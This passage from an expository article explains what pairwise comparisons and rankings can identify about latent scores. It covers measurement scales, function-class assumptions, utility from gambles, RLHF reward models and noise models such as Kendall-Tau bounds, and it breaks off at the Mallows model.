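# Learning a function from comparisons and rankings: what ordinal data can and cannot identify

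## Latent scores, comparisons and identification

Learning from comparisons is a branch of statistics and machine learning that uses judgements of the form "this one has more than that one". The learner assumes that each item has a hidden amount of a quantity, such as price, quality or loudness, and tries to recover those amounts from reports of which items have more. Psychologists were working on the problem by the 1920s, and recommendation systems and chatbot training now rely on such data. Comparisons are useful because most people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a calibrated number on either. But a comparison contains less information than a number, and some of the missing information cannot be recovered by collecting more comparisons.

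In *Regression with Comparisons*, Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to judge the prices of Seattle properties from their Airbnb descriptions. A worker either read one description and estimated the price per night, or read two and picked the more expensive property. Each of the 357 listings used for training received five price estimates. The researchers also drew 1,841 pairs of listings at random and showed each pair to two workers. A program then had to use these answers to learn how to price listings it had not seen, based on ten features such as the number of bedrooms and the review score.

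Each item x, here a listing, is assumed to have a hidden number f(x), called its latent score. A numeric label reports this score directly, usually with noise. Xu and colleagues write the label as y = f(x) + ε, where the error ε averages out to zero. A numeric label given by a person is called a rating. A pairwise comparison reports only which of f(x₁) and f(x₂) is larger. A ranking orders a set of n items, so it contains a comparison for every pair, n(n − 1)/2 in all. For 357 listings that makes 63,546 comparisons, of which the workers on Mechanical Turk saw about 3 per cent. Training data made up of comparisons or rankings is called ordinal supervision.

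The latent score is an assumption. We can look up the price of a holiday let, but not the true quality of a joke or a chatbot's answer. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) therefore start with the probability that people prefer the first item in each pair they compared. Scores may not fit these probabilities. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce the pattern, because f(A) would have to exceed itself. Pukdee and colleagues also show that the usual fitting procedure, which assumes the Bradley-Terry model (a logistic curve linking score differences to choice probabilities), returns scores even when no scores fit. Those scores are the closest approximation the model allows, so obtaining a score for every item does not show that latent scores exist.

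### Identification and estimation

Even if the scores exist, a learner may fail to find them, either because it has too little data or because even unlimited comparisons would not determine them.

Econometricians have the most developed vocabulary for identification. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of more than two dozen uses of the word "identification", Lewbel (2018) starts by assuming that the researcher knows everything that could be learned from unlimited data of the available type. A quantity is identified if that knowledge, together with the model's assumptions, leaves exactly one possible value for it. Two values are observationally equivalent if they would generate the same data, in which case no sample of any size can distinguish them. The identified set consists of all values that are observationally equivalent to the true one.

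In one of Lewbel's examples, a researcher observes what share of its budget each household spends on food and wants to know the average share spent on clothing. If food averages 30 per cent, clothing can average anything from 0 to 70 per cent. Surveying another million households would make the estimate for food more precise but would not narrow the range for clothing.

Estimation error, by contrast, shrinks with more data. Suppose that workers' guesses at the price of one flat scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of $40. The average of four guesses will typically miss by about $20, and the average of 400 by about $2. Now suppose that the workers only compare this flat with the one next door, and always answer correctly. The learner knows which flat costs more after one answer and learns nothing further from the next 399. The difference in price could still be one dollar or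 a thousand. Comparing the flat with many others would place it more precisely in the order of all flats, but would still not give its price in dollars. Xu and colleagues note that a learner can estimate f from numeric labels without comparisons, but not from ordinal supervision without labels.

Lewbel puts identification logically before estimation. When a quantity is not identified, no estimator can be relied on to converge to it as the sample grows. The remedy is a different kind of data or a further assumption, rather than a better algorithm or more of the same data.

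Assumptions matter for numeric labels too. Averaging workers' guesses recovers the true price only if their errors cancel. If every worker guesses 20 per cent low, the average will be 20 per cent low however many guesses are collected. Xu and colleagues set two targets for their lettings data, the actual asking price and the price that workers would estimate. Averaged guesses identify the estimated price almost by definition, but they identify the asking price only if workers are right on average, which the guesses alone cannot confirm.

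Data can also partly identify the scores, determining them except for a specific kind of change. For example, suppose three lettings, A, B and C, have true nightly prices of $60, $90 and $240. Every row of the following table gives the same answers to all three possible comparisons.

| Scores of A, B, C | Change from the true prices | Gap A to B, divided by gap B to C | Score of C, divided by score of A |
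|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 90, 240 | none | 1/5 | 4 |
| 120, 180, 480 | doubled | 1/5 | 4 |
| 130, 190, 490 | doubled, then 10 added | 1/5 | about 3.8 |
| 3,600, 8,100, 57,600 | squared | 1/11 | 16 |

Scores are identified up to a given kind of transformation if, with unlimited data, the score functions that remain possible differ only by transformations of that kind. Doubling and then adding 10 is an affine transformation, which multiplies all scores by one positive constant and adds another constant. If the data identify the scores up to an affine transformation, a learner cannot tell the first three rows apart but can rule out the fourth. The learner knows that the step from B to C is five times the step from A to B, and lacks only the unit and the zero point. Squaring positive numbers is a monotone transformation, a strictly increasing function that keeps the order but may change every gap.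 Error-free comparisons identify scores only up to a monotone transformation, so all four rows remain possible, as do the scores 1, 2, 3 and the scores 0, 239, 240.

Economists face the same situation when they infer a consumer's utility, meaning how well off the consumer is, from purchases. As Lewbel explains, purchases can reveal which bundles of goods the consumer prefers and which they rank equally, but not how much happier the preferred bundles make them. Researchers often respond by choosing one member of the identified set by convention, for instance by setting some score to zero. Lewbel calls such a choice a free normalisation if it doesn't affect the quantity the researcher wants to know. Setting the zero point is free if the aim is to find the most expensive letting, but not if the aim is to tell a host what to charge.

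### Scales of measurement

Psychologists had reached a similar classification through a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to settle the question, but its members still disagreed after seven years. One of the 19 members held that a law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until somebody could say what it meant to add two sensations. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale the committee had used as its test case, replied that there are several kinds of measurement. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by the transformations one can apply to the numbers without spoiling their use. A statistic suits a scale if those transformations leave it intact.

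An ordinal scale allows any order-preserving change. The classic example is the hardness of minerals, where the numbers record only which mineral is harder, so any other numbers in the same order would do as well. On such a scale it is meaningful to say that A is harder than B, but not that A is much harder than B. An interval scale allows only affine changes, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so comparisons of gaps are also meaningful. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is half the step from 20 to 40, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 18 and 36 degrees. Yet 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as 10, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios are meaningful only on a ratio scale, such as length, which has a true zero and allows only a change of unit. Stevens's list also includes a nominal scale, on which numbers are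 only names, like those on footballers' shirts.

The distinction matters when comparing averages. Suppose one host lets A and C from the table, and another lets two flats exactly like B. The first host's average price is $150 and the second's is $90. If we replace the three prices with 1, 9 and 10, which keep the order, the first host averages 5.5 and the second 9. The ordering alone therefore does not determine which host charges more on average. It does determine the median of the three listings, which is B under both sets of numbers.

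Stevens held that a scale's type depends on the operations that produced the numbers, so the same quantity can be measured on different scales in different datasets. Nightly price in dollars is on a ratio scale, but a learner who has seen only which listings are more expensive has an ordinal scale of price.

Stevens was willing to allow averages of ordinal data. He conceded that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that psychologists averaged them anyway, often with fruitful results, but he warned that such averages go wrong to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. Later users of his scheme were stricter. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to letting the scale type dictate the statistical method, and to building that rule into software. Their objection is to a rule about what analysts may compute, so it does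 not affect the arithmetic above. If two sets of scores fit the data equally well but give opposite answers to a question, the data do not settle it.

### Training AI systems on preferences

The distinction matters for AI because many language models learn part of their behaviour from people's choices between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, and researchers call this assignment a policy. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the language model was trained to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. The researchers used these comparisons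 to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. Finally, the language model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the model that had imitated the contractors. This last step uses numerical scores, although the contractors had only ranked the answers.

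This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still under revision in September 2026, describes it as the main method within one of three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on text. The other two are imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Human choices still play a part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists "preference selection" among the jobs that paid workers do to help improve the company's models.

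The researchers who built these systems knew that comparisons do not determine the position of the rewards. In an early experiment with simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) asked people to choose between video clips one or two seconds long, because in some domains they found this easier for people than giving an absolute score. They then rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread, noting that the position of the rewards was "underdetermined by our learning problem". Ouyang and colleagues likewise shifted their reward model's output so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. Such a shift is a free normalisation in Lewbel's sense, because adding the same constant to every answer's score does not change which policy scores highest.

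Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that reward differences, the gaps between scores, are identifiable under the choice model normally used in RLHF. This result depends on the model's assumption about how the size of a gap affects how often each option is chosen. Without some such assumption, the gaps are as undetermined as they were for the three lettings.

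*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example of what can then go wrong. Two candidate models answer three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units to the developer. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons. The paper also proves that no algorithm given only ordinal comparisons can pick the developer's most preferred model in every case. The theorem covers all possible preferences and all possible sets of candidate models, so it cannot be used to estimate how often or how badly real training runs go wrong. But it holds for any number of comparisons. A developer who suspected that style was crowding out medical accuracy could not be sure of fixing the problem by collecting more comparisons, because each one records only which answer is better,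 not by how much.

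## What an error-free ranking determines

If every reported comparison is correct and the learner can compare any items, it can learn the complete order of the items but provably nothing else about their scores.

Let f give each item its latent score, and let g be any strictly increasing function. Suppose we replace every score f(x) with g(f(x)). If f(x₁) > f(x₂), then g(f(x₁)) > g(f(x₂)), and items that tied still tie. Every comparison and ranking therefore stays the same, so even a learner with every possible comparison has no evidence that favours f over g(f).

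Conversely, if two score functions f and h order all items alike, ties included, then h is a monotone transformation of f. To see this, let g map each score f(x) to h(x). The function g is well defined because items with equal scores under f also have equal scores under h. It is strictly increasing because an item that scores higher than another under f also does so under h. Error-free comparisons therefore identify the scores up to a monotone transformation and no further.

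Both halves of the proof assume that scores exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for a finite set of items, they exist exactly when the judge can compare every pair and the comparisons are transitive. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

Suppose a judge ranks five cakes, P to T, from worst to best. Each row of the following table fits the ranking. The second row squares the scores in the first, and the third uses a function that climbs steeply and then levels off.

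| Scores | P | Q | R | S | T | Gap P to Q | Gap S to T | Mean of P and T | Mean of R and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| f² | 1 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 100 | 3 | 75 | 50.5 | 20.5 |
| 20 − 20/f | 0 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 15.5 |

T is the best cake in every row. The cake at each quantile, like the one at the median, also stays the same. Q always beats exactly a quarter of the other cakes, although its score changes. But the step from P to Q is a fifth of the step from S to T in the first row and five times the step from S to T in the third. The order of two averages can also reverse, as it did with the two hosts' prices. P and T have a higher mean than R and S in the first two rows but a lower one in the third.

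The same split affects measures of a program's accuracy. Suppose one program predicts all five scores correctly except that it swaps P and Q, and another swaps only S and T. Both put nine of the ten pairs in the right order, whichever row is true. Their mean squared errors (the average squared difference between predicted and true scores) depend on which row is true. If it is the first row, swapping P and Q gives an error of 0.4 and swapping S and T gives an error of 10. If it is the third row, the errors are 40 and 1.6. Someone who has only the judge's ranking can tell that the programs order the cakes equally well, but not which one predicts the scores better.

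### Assumptions about the function

The ambiguity shrinks if the learner can assume that f belongs to a particular class of functions, because this rules out any transformation that takes f out of the class.

A linear function has the form f(x) = w·x + b, where x lists an item's features, w gives each feature a weight and b is a constant. Suppose a holiday flat costs $20 a night, plus $30 for each bedroom and $10 for each point of its review score. If one flat has an extra bedroom but a review score two points lower than another's, it costs $30 − $20 = $10 more. The constant $20 is part of both prices, so it cancels. Doubling both weights would make the difference $20, but the same flat would still be more expensive. In general, a comparison shows only whether w·(x₁ − x₂) is positive or negative, which doesn't depend on b or the length of the vector w.

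Comparisons reveal the direction of w. Suppose w and v are weight vectors of length one that point in different directions, and the first of two items has features equal to the second's plus w − v. The first item scores higher under w, because w·(w − v) = 1 − w·v is positive, and lower under v, because v·(w − v) = w·v − 1 is negative. Comparing these two items therefore distinguishes w from v. If the items differ from one another in every direction, comparisons identify a linear function up to an affine transformation. For example, a learner can discover that a bedroom is worth three review points, but not that it is worth $30.

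The features must vary independently for this to work. *CPR-IE* (2026) proposes an efficiency metric with three weighted attributes and proves that ordinal data cannot separate the weights if one attribute is an exact combination of the others. For example, if every flat had one bathroom per bedroom, no comparison could show how much each contributed to the price.

Narrowing the possibilities from monotone to affine transformations also requires the function to be linear. If the true price were the exponential of a linear function, every comparison would come out the same, but the learner's estimates of relative price gaps would be wrong. Comparisons can sometimes show that no weights fit, but this rules out linear functions and all their monotone transformations together, so comparisons can never favour a linear function over its exponential.

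Weaker assumptions rule out fewer transformations. In their theory for general functions, Xu and colleagues assume that f stays between −M and M and that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ˢ, where L is a positive constant and s lies between 0 and 1. The second condition prevents a small change in an item's features from causing a large jump in its score. They write that comparisons identify f only "up to certain monotonic transformations". Other monotone transformations would break the bound or the smoothness condition.

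For example, let x be a single feature between 0 and 1, let f(x) = x, and set M, L and s to 1. Tripling the scores is impossible because they would exceed M, and squaring them is impossible because x² has a slope of almost 2 near x = 1, while L allows at most 1. But x/2 and x²/2 remain possible, along with infinitely many other functions. The gaps differ between these two, since the first half of the range accounts for half of the total rise under x/2 and a quarter under x²/2.

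### Learning to predict comparisons

A learner who cannot recover the scores can aim to predict further comparisons instead. *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons* (Balcan, Vitercik and White, 2016) studies this problem for functions that give a value to every bundle of goods chosen from a list of n. With 100 goods there are 2¹⁰⁰ bundles, so the learner has to generalise from a tiny fraction of them.

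Balcan and colleagues call a class of functions comparator-learnable with separation α(n) if some efficient algorithm can learn to predict comparisons for every function in the class. The algorithm draws bundles at random, queries which are worth more, and produces a prediction rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule must have at most an ε chance of error on two new random bundles, S and S′. An error means that S′ is worth at least α(n) times as much as S but the rule ranks S higher, so mistakes on pairs whose values differ by less than that factor do not count. The algorithm must achieve this for any ε and δ between 0 and 1, using a number of bundles at most polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

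If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its goods, the function is linear and the separation is 1, so the test covers every pair. Monotone submodular functions are harder to learn. With these functions, adding a good never lowers a bundle's value, but the good adds no more to a large bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it. For example, a second umbrella is worth less than the first. Balcan and colleagues prove that this class is comparator-learnable with separation √n, where n is the number of goods, so with 100 goods the guarantee covers pairs in which one bundle is worth at least ten times as much as the other.

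Their algorithm uses an earlier result that some power of a linear function approximates any monotone submodular function to within a factor of √n. It draws a few bundles as landmarks and sorts them by value. If two landmarks' values differ by a factor of √n or more, some linear rule must separate the bundles below the lower landmark from those above the higher one. Comparisons don't reveal which landmarks are that far apart, so the algorithm looks for such a rule for every pair. It keeps the pairs for which it finds one, except those that enclose another such pair.

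Balcan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm using a polynomial number of samples can achieve a separation that grows more slowly than n^(1/3)/log n. They construct a family of submodular functions that give each of a very large number of bundles either a high or a low value. Every pattern of high and low values occurs somewhere in the family, so comparisons among the sampled bundles don't help the algorithm rank two new ones. This lower bound nearly matches the √n result but leaves some room for a better algorithm.

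The missing scale is probably not what makes monotone submodular functions so hard to learn, since Balcan and colleagues knew of no method that could approximate them to within a factor better than √n even from numeric labels. Tighter assumptions, such as a limit on the function's curvature κ, help more. Curvature measures how far a submodular function is from a simple sum, and is 0 for a sum. Balcan and colleagues show that a separation of 1/(1 − κ) is achievable, so with κ = 0.5 the guarantee covers every pair in which one bundle is worth at least twice as much as the other.

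### Incomplete comparisons

Few datasets include every pair. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, calculate how many error-free comparisons a learner needs to find a complete ranking. There are n! possible rankings of n items, and each answer can at best halve the number still possible, so the learner needs at least log₂(n!) answers in the worst case. Standard sorting algorithms, which use previous answers to choose each comparison, need about n log₂ n. For the 357 Seattle listings in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the minimum is about 2,500 comparisons and sorting takes about 3,000. The workers compared only 1,841 pairs, so even error-free answers alone would not have been guaranteed to determine the order.

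Choosing pairs at random is much less efficient. Only a direct comparison can order two items that are next to each other in the ranking, because every other item is either above both or below both. A random sample therefore determines the full ranking only if it includes all 356 neighbouring pairs of listings. Even a sample of 99 per cent of all pairs has about a 3 per cent chance of doing so.

Assumptions about the items can replace many of the missing comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak assume that each item has a known position in d-dimensional space and that the judge ranks items by their distance from an unknown point. For example, suppose there are ten cafés on a street and a customer who lives there prefers whichever is nearer home. Each comparison shows which side of the midpoint between two cafés the customer lives on. The 45 midpoints divide the street into 46 stretches, so only 46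 rankings are possible, compared with 3,628,800 without this structure. In d dimensions, the number of possible rankings of n items grows roughly as n²ᵈ. An algorithm that skips comparisons whose results follow from earlier ones then needs, on average, a number of comparisons proportional to d log n.

With enough cafés, the stretches become so short that the comparisons locate the customer's home, which gives the distance to every café in metres. The scale comes from the map and from the assumption that the score is distance rather than, say, its square.

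Rankings within separate groups do not determine how items in different groups compare. Suppose judges rank three cakes at one village fair and three at another, and nobody compares cakes from different fairs. The data then allow 20 ways of interleaving the two rankings, and they also allow a different monotone transformation of each fair's scores. A single order requires comparisons between the fairs, but one comparison may not be enough. If the best cake at the first fair loses to the worst at the second, the whole order follows. If it wins, 19 of the 20 orders remain. Choice frequencies for the same pairs can determine more, if the learner knows how they depend on the differences between scores.

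Preference data for language models often have this unconnected form, because people usually compare two answers to the same prompt. The proof of Whitfill and Slocum's theorem about choosing between models relies on this. Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical question, model B gives the better answer to a request for a poem, and the models are otherwise identical. One developer cares more about the medical question and another about the poem, but they agree on which answer to each prompt is better. Their comparison data are therefore identical, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both developers, and one developer gets the wrong model.

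A single ranking of all four answers would often leave the choice undetermined, because the choice depends on whether the gain on one prompt is larger than the loss on the other. A ranking determines which of two gaps is larger only if one lies inside the other.

### Comparisons between gambles

Comparisons can reveal the relative sizes of gaps if the items are gambles, which give one outcome or another with known probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the theory in 1944, developing an idea Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926. In this theory, the latent score of an outcome is its utility, and the expected utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

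The order of the outcomes is not enough to rank gambles by expected utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one gamble offers equal chances of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another offers equal chances of 0 and 5. Their expected utilities are 3 and 2.5. Raising the highest utility from 5 to 10 leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged but raises the second gamble's expected utility to 5, above the first gamble's. A person's choice between the two gambles is therefore evidence about the size of the utilities.

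The encyclopedia uses three holidays to show how to measure those sizes. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. A researcher offers a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. The person chooses Bangkok when p = 0.5 and the gamble when p = 0.9. Further choices narrow the range until the researcher finds the probability at which the person is indifferent, say 3/4. The probabilities supply the scale, so the person never has to state a number.

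If the person ranks gambles by expected utility, Bangkok must have the same utility as the gamble. Setting Amsterdam to 0 and Cardiff to 1 gives Bangkok a utility of ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. The step in utility from Amsterdam to Bangkok is therefore three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Setting Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5 instead gives Bangkok a utility of 4, and the ratio is still three to one.

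Squaring the utilities 0, ¾ and 1 gives 0, 9/16 and 1. This keeps the order of the holidays, so no number of comparisons between the holidays themselves could rule out the squared utilities. But the squared utilities imply that the person would accept any gamble with p above 9/16, so the person's choice of Bangkok over the gamble at p = 0.65 is enough to rule them out.

The same method works for any number of outcomes. Once the researcher fixes the utilities of the worst and best outcomes, each other outcome's indifference probability determines its position between them. Any two utility functions that fit all the choices can therefore differ only because of the values chosen for the worst and best outcomes, so they are affine transformations of each other.

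Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a utility function exists if and only if the person's preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two gambles, and the comparisons are transitive. Whenever one option ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as the middle option (continuity). If the person prefers one gamble to another, mixing each with the same third gamble in the same proportion does not reverse the preference (independence).

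This is consistent with the monotone-transformation result. If all gambles have positive expected utilities, squaring these expected utilities leaves every comparison between gambles unchanged. The theorem recovers the gaps between utilities because it requires a gamble's score to be the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The score is then a linear function of the probabilities, with the utilities as coefficients, and comparisons identify a linear function up to an affine transformation.

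Real choices sometimes break the independence condition. Maurice Allais described a case in 1953, which the encyclopedia presents as a draw from 100 tickets. Many people prefer a guaranteed $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Yet many of them also prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 tickets that pay $2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires 34u($2,400) to exceed 33u($2,500), and the second requires the opposite. No utilities fit both preferences, so the researcher cannot use these choices to measure the gaps between utilities.

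Even when utilities fit, they may reflect more than how much someone likes each outcome. A cautious traveller may demand a higher chance of Cardiff than a bold one who likes each city just as much, so the indifference probability alone cannot distinguish a dislike of risk from a fondness for Bangkok.

Whitfill and Slocum apply the same mathematics to language models. A policy is in effect a gamble over answers for each prompt. Comparisons of whole policies that met the four conditions would identify the reward up to one positive factor shared by all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt. Because the factor is shared, a developer could compare gains on different prompts, which error-free comparisons of answers within each prompt do not allow. Collecting comparisons of whole policies would be slow, however. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a person might need weeks to decide which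 of two chatbots they prefer overall.

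## Noise models based on comparison accuracy and Kendall-Tau distance

People make mistakes when they compare things, so a learner needs some assumption about how often their answers are wrong. Xu and colleagues use three assumptions that sound alike but allow very different mistakes. The first limits the error rate on every pair of items, the second limits the average error rate over all pairs, and the third limits the distance between a reported ranking and the true one.

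### Three limits on error

The per-pair accuracy model is the strictest. Let Zᵢⱼ equal 1 if the report puts item i above item j, and 0 otherwise. The model assumes that, for some constant λ > 0 and every pair of items,

P(Zᵢⱼ = I{f(xᵢ) > f(xⱼ)}) ≥ ½ + λ.

Here I{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the left-hand side is the probability that the report matches the truth. With λ = 0.3, every comparison has at least an 80 per cent chance of being correct, and this chance can vary between pairs.

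The average-error model limits only the error rate on random pairs. If X and X′ are two items drawn at random, and Z is +1 when the report puts X higher and −1 when it puts X′ higher, then

P(Z ≠ sign(f(X) − f(X′))) ≤ ν.

Xu and colleagues use this model for linear functions, and note that the error on any particular pair can be arbitrary. Accuracy of at least ½ + λ on every pair implies an average error of at most ½ − λ, but the converse does not hold. Suppose one holiday letting in 20 is a houseboat, houseboats are the most expensive lettings, and workers always judge them to be the cheapest. If the workers make no other mistakes, they are wrong only when exactly one of the two lettings is a houseboat. That is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent of random pairs, so the average error is below 0.1. But because the workers are always wrong about those pairs, repeating the questions would not correct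 the houseboats' ranking.

The noisy-ranking model starts from a complete ranking instead of separate comparisons. Let π(i) be the position of item i in the true order of n items, and π̂(i) its position in the reported ranking. Xu and colleagues assume that

Σᵢ,ⱼ I{(π(i) − π(j))(π̂(i) − π̂(j)) < 0} ≤ νn².

The product is negative exactly when the two rankings put i and j in opposite order, so the sum measures the Kendall-Tau distance between the rankings. The sum runs over ordered pairs and therefore counts each reversal twice, as (i, j) and as (j, i). The following table applies the formula to a ranking of five cakes, for which n² = 25.

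| Change to the true ranking | Pairs reversed | Sum over ordered pairs | Smallest possible ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours swap places | 1 | 2 | 0.08 |
| The top cake moves to the bottom | 4 | 8 | 0.32 |
| The whole ranking is upside down | 10 | 20 | 0.80 |

*Label Ranking through Nonparametric Regression* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and Psaroudaki, 2022) counts each pair once, so the three distances would be 1, 4 and 10, or 10, 40 and 100 per cent of the ten pairs. Counting each pair twice and dividing by n² gives the probability that the two rankings disagree about two items drawn at random, when the same item can be drawn twice. For long lists, ν therefore means almost the same in the noisy-ranking model as in the average-error model.

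Kendall-Tau distance does not depend on the scores, and it can be larger for a mistake that matters less. Suppose five flats cost $60, $61, $62, $63 and $500 a night. Swapping the two most expensive flats gives the same ν as swapping the two cheapest, 0.08, although the first two differ by $437 and the second two by $1. Swapping the $60 and $63 flats reverses five pairs, because each also changes places with the two flats between them. This gives a ν of 0.4, although the prices of these four flats differ by at most $3.

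Kendall-Tau distance distinguishes a slightly wrong ranking from a badly wrong one, which matters in practice. Fotakis and colleagues trained decision trees on simulated rankings of five options, using 50 different noise distributions. They found that average Kendall-Tau agreement with the truth was a better measure of the noise than the share of rankings with any mistake. Fully grown trees agreed with the true rankings about as well as their training data did, so they had learned the noise too.

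### Kinds of mistake

The three models differ in which mistakes they allow.

| | Per-pair accuracy | Average error | Noisy ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where errors fall | At random, with a limited chance on every pair | Anywhere, even always on the same pairs | Anywhere, up to the total allowed |
| Cycles | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Asking again | May bring a fresh error or the same one | May bring the same error every time | Does not arise, as the ranking is fixed |
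| Size of the score gap | Same minimum accuracy for every gap | No required effect on errors | No required effect on errors |

An adversary can do a lot of damage with a low average error by concentrating the mistakes. If ν = 0.01, the adversary can reverse the order within a tenth of the items, because only 1 per cent of random pairs have both items in that tenth. *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proves a related result about sorting items into two classes. The learner ranks the items and then chooses a cut-off. If the comparisons behind the ranking are wrong for a share ν of random pairs, even the best cut-off can misclassify a share √ν of the items, which is 10 per cent when ν = 0.01.

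Another way to limit an adversary is to cap the number of lies. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026) studies a learner that repeatedly proposes a complete ranking of n items and is shown one pair that is supposedly in the wrong order. If at most k of these replies are false, the learner needs on the order of n log n + nk rounds, so each lie adds on the order of n rounds. Each lie would add only a constant number of rounds if the learner could predict each pair separately, without having to combine the predictions into a ranking. Separate predictions can form cycles. For example, if the rankings still under consideration are ABC, BCA and CAB, most of them put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

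Random errors also produce cycles. Suppose the true order of three items is A, B, C, and each comparison is independently correct with probability 0.8. The answers form a cycle if only the comparison of A with C is wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, or if only that comparison is right, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. A triple is therefore cyclic with probability 0.16. If workers compared every pair of the 357 Seattle listings from Xu and colleagues' price experiment with this accuracy, their answers would contain about 1.2 million three-way cycles.

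Repeating a question helps if the errors are independent, as when a worker sometimes clicks the wrong button. If each answer is correct 80 per cent of the time, the majority of three is correct 90 per cent of the time, and the majority of 11 is correct 99 per cent. As Braverman and Mossel point out in *Noisy sorting without resampling* (2007), a learner can then run an ordinary sorting algorithm, repeat each question a number of times proportional to log n, and recover the exact order with high probability. But repetition does not help if a misleading photograph fools every worker in the same way. It may also be impossible, as in Braverman and Mossel's example of a football league, where nobody can replay a match to check whether the better team won.

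The per-pair accuracy model is often unrealistic because it requires the same minimum accuracy for flats $1 apart as for flats $400 apart. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) analyses models in which accuracy depends on the gap through a link function. One of these is the Bradley-Terry model, in which accuracy approaches 50% as the gap shrinks, so no λ works for all pairs unless the gaps have a minimum size.

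### Pairs close to a coin flip

The Tsybakov condition allows some comparisons to be almost random but requires them to be rare. Fotakis and colleagues apply it to rankings that depend on a case x, such as a customer who ranks a fixed set of options. Let pᵢⱼ(x) be the probability that the noisy ranking for x puts option i above option j. The condition requires constants a, between 0 and 1, and B > 0 such that, for a random x and every t ≥ 0,

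P(|pᵢⱼ(x) − ½| < 2t) ≤ B · t^(a/(1 − a)).

For example, suppose a = 0.5 and B = 4, so the right-hand side is 4t. Then pᵢⱼ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 for at most 20 per cent of customers (t = 0.05), and between 0.49 and 0.51 for at most 2 per cent (t = 0.005). A larger a makes values of pᵢⱼ near 0.5 rarer. With a = 0.75 and B = 64, the limits fall to 0.8 per cent and 0.0008 per cent.

A learner with a single list of items can use the same condition by drawing random pairs of items instead of random customers. Comparisons whose accuracy depends on the gap between two items' scores can then meet it, provided that few pairs have nearly equal scores. The drawback is that, in 2018, Xu and colleagues knew of no computationally efficient algorithm for combining comparisons into a complete ranking under this kind of noise.

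The Tsybakov condition limits how many pairs are nearly random, but it does not prevent the more likely answers from forming a cycle. Fotakis and colleagues therefore add a separate assumption, strict stochastic transitivity, which rules out exact ties and requires that if i is more likely than not to beat j, and j is more likely than not to beat k, then i is more likely than not to beat k. A single ranking then has the smallest expected Kendall-Tau distance from the noisy rankings, and an item's position in it is one plus the number of items that are more likely than not to beat it. Per-pair accuracy guarantees this transitivity because the more likely answer is always the true one.

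### The Mallows model

A bound on Kendall-Tau distance does not say which rankings within the bound are more likely. The Mallows model supplies a probability for every ranking. Braverman and Mossel (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, write it as

P(π̂ | π) = e^(−β·d(π̂, π)) / Z(β).

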